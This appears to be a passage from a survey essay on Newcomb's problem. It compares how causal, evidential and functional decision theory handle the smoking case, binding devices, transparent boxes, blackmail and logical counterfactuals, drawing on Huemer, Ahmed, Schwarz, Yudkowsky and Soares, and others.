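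Schwarz argues more generally that one group's doing better than another matters only if both faced the same choice, and that the two sides disagree about when people face the same choice. For Ahmed, they do if they have the same information, and by that standard one-boxers do better. Schwarz also requires everything outside their control to be the same, including the contents of the box, and then two-boxers always do better by $1,000. He admits he has no neutral argument for this standard, but sees none for Ahmed's either. If that is right, the difference in wealth can't settle who is rational, and evidential decision theory has to be judged on its other consequences.

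### The smoking case

The best-known awkward consequence concerns an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but an inborn predisposition causes lung disease and separately makes people smoke. You would enjoy smoking but care much more about your health, and you don't know whether you have the predisposition. Nozick's story of the man who may have inherited a fatal gene for scholarship has the same structure.

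Suppose that smoking is worth 10 units to you, that the disease costs 1,000, and that everyone with the predisposition gets it. Suppose also that the probability that you have the predisposition is 80% if you smoke and 20% if you don't. The evidential expected utilities seem to be:

Smoking: 10 − 0.8 × 1,000 = −790

Not smoking: 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Evidential decision theory appears to recommend giving up smoking, a harmless pleasure in this case, to avoid bad news. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, says that almost everyone agrees this is the wrong advice. A causal decision theorist uses the same probability of disease for both acts and recommends smoking, which is better by 10 units.

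The usual answer, which Ahmed endorses, is the tickle defence. The predisposition presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge, the "tickle", and you can tell whether you have that urge. Once you have taken that into account, smoking is no further evidence of the predisposition. Suppose you feel the urge, and 80% of people who feel it have the predisposition, whether or not they smoke. Smoking then has an expected utility of −790, and not smoking −800. If you don't feel the urge, and 20% of people who don't feel it have the predisposition, again whether or not they smoke, the values are −190 and −200. Evidential decision theory recommends smoking in both cases.

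Lewis objects that you may not know your own motives. Subconscious desires can also move you, so your act could still reveal something that introspection had missed. Coelho's *Against Newcomb* reports an answer from José Luis Bermúdez. To face the conflict between the two theories at all, you have to know your own probabilities and utilities, and these already include how much you like smoking. That answer deals with hidden desires in an idealized agent, but it doesn't help if the predisposition works in some other way, for example by making people more likely to give in to an urge that everyone has. Your act would then still be evidence of disease after you had examined all your desires, and an evidentialist would have to accept that you shouldn't smoke.

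An evidentialist who one-boxes also needs the defence not to apply to Newcomb's problem. If you could feel whatever the predictor's scan detected, your choice would give you no further evidence about the money. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, notes that the two theories agree in that situation, and both would then recommend taking both boxes. So an evidentialist who smokes and one-boxes has to hold that introspection reveals the cause of smoking but not the basis of the prediction. This is reasonable if the problem stipulates it, but the verdict then depends on how much you know about yourself.

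### Learning that you are a one-boxer

Pruss (2025) starts from this kind of self-knowledge in a September blog post, *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*. Suppose the predictor is very accurate but fallible, and you learn that you have the character of a one-boxer. You can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing and the million is there, so you should obviously take both boxes, even if you expect that you won't. If you learn instead that you have the character of a two-boxer, you should still take both. Pruss concludes that one-boxing principles, unlike two-boxing principles, are unstable, because it is irrational to follow them once you find that you are firmly committed to them.

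An evidentialist can agree that anyone who knows for certain what is in the box should take both. But learning about your character gives you only strong evidence of the prediction, and your act may provide more evidence. Suppose that, among people with a one-boxer's character, the million is there for 99% of those who one-box and 60% of those who change their minds, because the scan also picked up signs of wavering. Evidential decision theory still recommends one box, because the difference of 0.39 is far above the required 0.001. Pruss's argument works against the theory only if knowing your character removes almost all of the evidence that your act would otherwise provide.

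If it does, evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. An evidentialist who changes her mind is still following her rule, which is to maximize evidential expected utility, not to one-box whatever she learns. So Pruss has found an instability in a fixed commitment to one-boxing, but not in the evidentialist's rule.

She should be more troubled by her attitude to this knowledge before she has it. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which you may look inside the opaque box for free, or pay to choose without looking. An evidentialist knows that she would take both boxes after looking, whatever she saw, and that the predictor would probably have foreseen this. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. For any smaller fee, she would still end up richer on average than a causal decision theorist, but it is strange to pay so much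 to avoid free information about the thing you are deciding.

Elga dramatizes this in the second scene of the play. Professor Evidentia is about to fire a stun gun at the donor, for the donor's own good. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the donor twenty equally painful shocks. Shocking the donor now is therefore strong evidence that the donor will have suffered one shock in total rather than twenty. The donor remembers last week and tries to tell Evidentia what happened, but Evidentia covers her ears, because she would see no point in the shock once she knew.

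Elga thinks that the outlets and the stun gun are essentially the same problem, so a decision theory that approves of one professor's behaviour should condemn the other's. Hardly any decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are irrational, though many readers will feel that they are. Elga suspects that our intuitions mislead us in at least one of the cases, perhaps because we can't help suspecting that the outlets are ordinary outlets and the device is an ordinary smoke detector. Huemer's side and Ahmed's then each have to explain away the intuition that counts against them.

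### Which premise the evidentialist rejects

An evidentialist rejects the second premise in the reconstruction of Huemer's argument, that outcomes should be weighted by what the act would bring about. Without that premise, the fact that the box's contents are fixed no longer justifies using a single probability *q*.

She can also ask why causation should have this special role in rational choice. Spencer's review describes a dilemma that Huw Price and Yang Liu pose for causal decision theorists. If causation is an objective feature of the world, it is mysterious why it should determine what is rational. If it depends on the chooser's point of view, one-boxing may count as causing the million to be there, in which case Huemer's third premise would be false.

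Spencer suggests answering the first half of the dilemma by appealing to actual value, as Spencer and Wells do to defend two-boxing. Causation would then matter only because it determines an act's actual value. However, Spencer leaves open whether a causal account of actual value is defensible.

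## Functional decision theory and deciding in advance

### Binding yourself before the prediction

Suppose you hear about Newcomb's problem a day before the predictor examines you, and someone offers you a device that will make you take one box tomorrow, whatever you think by then. Causal decision theorists generally agree that you should use it. Huemer's reasoning supports the same advice, because the boxes are still empty and the device would influence what goes into them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, using the device has a causal expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you don't use it and would take both boxes, you can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it is worth paying up to $979,000 for the device.

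You can consistently pay so much to make yourself one-box and yet take both boxes if you never got the device. Using the device today causes the predictor to forecast one-boxing, but if you leave the $1,000 behind tomorrow, the only effect is that you lose $1,000. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, adds that people who have bound themselves don't decide anything when the boxes arrive, but carry out a plan like automatons. On this view, a rational person might end up one-boxing but could never rationally decide to.

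In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky quotes a dialogue in which James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, defends a similar position. Rachel took the $1,000 and admits she wishes she were the type who refuses it, like Irene. Joyce says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. Yudkowsky thinks this can't be right, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. He argues that if all you envy is someone's choice, you can make it yourself: "Just do the act you envy." Huemer could answer that Rachel's opaque box is already empty, so copying Irene now would not get her what she envies.

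Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, draw a different lesson from binding. A causal decision theorist would want a device that made her one-box if it took effect before the prediction. In the case of the inborn predisposition, she would refuse a device that made her give up smoking, even if it took effect before the disease developed, because it wouldn't lower her risk. Yet she treats the later choices alike, since in each the large prize is already settled and she can only add a small gain. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the two problems differ in a way that matters for decisions, and they propose a theory that recommends one-boxing and smoking.

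### Choosing the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory developed almost entirely outside universities. As morallawwithin recounts, it grew out of long discussions between Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, and other users of the website LessWrong, especially Wei Dai.

The theory treats your way of making decisions as a mathematical function. The inputs are your beliefs, goals and observations, and the output is an act. When you deliberate, you work out this function's output, much as a calculator works out a sum.

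More than one thing can compute the same function. Two calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that Newcomb's predictor is reliable because it has an accurate model of how you reason, which makes it like the second calculator. Yesterday it computed what your decision procedure would output, and today you are computing the same thing. They call the relation between a function and everything that computes it subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is a special case of this relation, but mere correlation is not. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

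To evaluate an act, you suppose that your procedure outputs it, change everything that depends on that output, and hold the rest fixed. The difference from causal decision theory is in what you suppose:

Causal: choose the act *a* that maximizes E(V | do(your act = *a*))

Functional: choose the act *a* that maximizes E(V | do(your procedure's output = *a*))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that you set one variable directly and update only what depends on it. In the causal formula, your winnings depend on your act but the forecast doesn't. In the functional formula, your act and the forecast both depend on the procedure's output. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same values as when you chose whether to bind yourself.

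The evidential calculation gives the same two figures, but functional decision theory doesn't use your act as evidence. The difference matters in Pruss's objection to one-boxing, where an evidentialist who learned enough about her own one-boxing character would take both boxes. A functional decision theorist would still take one, because when she considers two-boxing, she supposes that her procedure outputs two-boxing, in which case the predictor foresaw it.

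In the smoking case, the condition that causes the disease doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so the probability of disease stays the same whatever the procedure outputs. The functional theorist therefore smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this case badly confused, because it requires people who don't know their own desires. They prefer an example where the tickle defence can't help. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. It writes to ask you for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and you will pay, or the house has termites and you won't.

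Once you have the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound. Under evidential decision theory, you should therefore pay, however well you know yourself. Under the other two theories, you should refuse, because paying has no effect on termites. If the probability of termites is *p*, people who refuse lose *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and people who pay lose that amount plus $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

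### Where the theory parts from Huemer

A functional decision theorist can accept Huemer's premise that you should maximize expected utility. She can also accept that nothing you do now will change what is in the box, since Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any signal travels back from the choice to the prediction. Like an evidentialist, she rejects his premise that outcomes should be weighted by what the act would bring about, but she replaces causation with dependence on her decision procedure rather than with evidence.

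Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that dominance gives two-boxers a separate argument. To say that an act does better in every state, you have to decide what stays fixed while the act varies, and that is what is in dispute. They compare varying the act while holding the forecast fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048.

Schwarz (2018) rejects the comparison in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee report on an earlier submission of their paper. When a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if you took one box, she imagines that your procedure outputs one-boxing and you do it. If the million isn't there, the predictor made a mistake, as any fallible predictor can. Huemer's calculation therefore doesn't require imagining anything impossible. The calculator comparison is stronger when the predictor cannot err, because the two-boxer then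 has to say that taking the other option would have made it err.

How the predictor works also matters in functional decision theory, and the usual description of the problem doesn't specify it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a predictor could be accurate enough to create the conflict by using statistical patterns in facts such as people's ages, grades or birthplaces. He thinks you should take both boxes in that case. Functional decision theory seems to recommend the same, since a forecast based on your age is more like the smoking gene than the second calculator.

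Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, anything that works like a mind has experiences, so the simulated person would be conscious and you couldn't tell whether you were that person. Causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and you want the real participant to get the money. Taking one box gives you an even chance of causing the predictor to put in $1,000,000 and an even chance of giving up $1,000. Huemer's premise that your choice comes too late would be false if you were the simulation. If Neal is right about both kinds of predictor, causal and functional decision theory disagree only about predictors in between, which model your reasoning closely but don't create a conscious person who might be you.

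### When both boxes are transparent

Functional and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in Gary Drescher's version of the problem, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You see that both are full.

Causal decision theory says to take both, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory agrees, as it does whenever you already know what is in the box. Functional decision theory tells you to leave the $1,000. It asks what your procedure should output when it receives the sight of two full boxes as input, and it counts the cases where you would have seen something else. With a 99% accurate predictor, and assuming that you would take both boxes if the second were empty, the figures are:

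Leaving the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking case | Smoke | Refrain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke |
| Both boxes transparent and full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

Some one-boxers accept functional decision theory's verdict in the last row. Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes reasoned as evidentialists. They argued instead that committing to one box makes the million likely, and after some discussion many agreed that this also applies when the boxes are transparent.

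To make the verdict seem less strange, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a case from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take you to the city only if you are going to pay her $1,000 when you get there. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, you should keep the money once you have arrived, so the driver would probably have left you behind if you followed either. Many people think you should pay. As with the boxes, you get something worth $1,000,000 only if someone predicts that you will give up $1,000 afterwards.

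A two-boxer can point out that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. If avoiding that betrayal is worth more than $1,000 to you, you should pay under causal decision theory too. Without that motive, the intuition that you should pay is weaker, and it gives less support to leaving money in a transparent box.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory gives insane advice once you know what situation you are in. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin you, you could stop her by paying $1, and you will never face anything like this again. If she is good enough at predicting who pays, then under functional decision theory you should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

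He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The advice to refuse is also less extreme than it sounds. If ruin would cost you $1,000,000 and *e* is the probability that the blackmailer mistakenly targets someone who would refuse, then refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average. Paying costs at most $1, so under the theory you should refuse only if she makes this mistake less than once in a million times. When a reader raised a similar point, Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough that, under the theory, you shouldn't pay.

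Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional agents do better. Among people who see two full boxes, those who take both get $1,000 more, and the same is true among people who see that the second box is empty. Functional agents do better only if we also count how often people see a full second box. He accepts that this would matter to an engineer designing an agent, but he would rather build a causal agent that cares about other people. Such an agent wouldn't betray its twin in a prisoner's dilemma, and one with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

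Even the engineer can't assume that one-boxers do better overall. In a case Schwarz calls "Newcomb's Revenge", you again face a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. This time a demon has tried to predict what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would two-box in that problem, and nothing if she predicted that you would one-box. All three theories say to take both boxes now. If the demon is right, people who would two-box in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and people who would one-box leave with $1,000.

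Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated a case like this. They claim only that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends on how you behave in the problem at hand. The demon pays people for what they would do in a different problem, and any theory will do badly if someone punishes people for what it advises in another problem. This reply identifies a real difference, because you can qualify for the million in the original problem by being someone who takes one box there, but no choice in Newcomb's Revenge would qualify you for the demon's million.

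But the reply relies on a disputed sense of "depends". Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist will call the original problem unfair too, since what you get depends partly on the contents of a box you can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness.

One of Schwarz's readers offers a more practical defence, arguing that vengeful demons are rare, while people constantly decide whether to trust us by predicting what we will do, which is a good reason to become trustworthy. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so many of these everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems.

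Schwarz's *Procreation* case has no demon. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you might never have been born, so it recommends having them. A causal decision theorist remains childless and happy. A reader objects that the comparison is unfair, because the causal decision theorist's existence never depended on what her own theory recommends. The case still shows that functional decision theory can require you to accept a worse life for the sake of a birth that has already happened.

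Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a formal measure of performance that might help with such comparisons. The measure is how well a population would do if someone imposed a given theory on everyone, for example through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one, on which people should maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. A two-boxer could accept the measure as a guide to what we should teach people and still deny that it determines what you should do once the boxes are full.

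### Supposing that a program had a different output

Functional decision theory also lacks a full account of what would follow if your decision procedure gave a different output. If your procedure outputs one-boxing, that is a mathematical truth, just as it is that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, you have to suppose that this truth is false and work out what else would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "technical rather than philosophical", though they also say that finding out which things depend on a procedure is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper that defends the theory, also accepts that a full statement of it would need an account of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar.

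Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, argued in October in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026) that the problem is philosophical as well as difficult. In her view, there are no counterfactuals about what would be true if a program returned a different output from the one it in fact returns. Functional decision theory needs such counterfactuals, so she concludes that it is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalize it. She directs this criticism at the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published, not at every related theory.

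Some standard theories of arithmetic can prove what a program returns whenever it returns something. If your procedure returns "one box", such a theory proves that it does, and so proves that it doesn't return "two boxes". Adding the assumption that it does return "two boxes" creates a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. As Schwarz had already noted, it would follow that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. A functional theorist needs a rule that allows the first conclusion and blocks the others.

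The main reply is that everyone needs to reason about impossible suppositions. morallawwithin gives the example of a program that searches for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about even numbers. It seems both meaningful and true that if there were a counterexample below ten billion, the program would have found it. morallawwithin adds that if someone had proposed causal decision theory before we had good theories of causation, the lack of such a theory would not have counted against it.

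*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, November 2026) makes a related point that defenders of the theory could use. If a delivery robot is deterministic, "if it had taken the other route" already supposes something logically impossible, and causal decision theorists rely on such conditionals all the time.

These replies show that we can't dismiss impossible suppositions as nonsense, but functional decision theory's suppositions are still harder to evaluate than Huemer's. To apply Huemer's method to the robot, you can imagine a small physical disturbance that sends it down the other road, without changing any arithmetic. You could also send a second robot down that road to see how long the route takes. A functional theorist has to suppose that the procedure has a different output and then say what else changes with it, including what happens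 to predictors that run only roughly the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares specify these dependencies by hand in their examples. This is easy if the problem stipulates that the predictor has an accurate model of your reasoning, but they have no general method for working out the dependencies when it doesn't.
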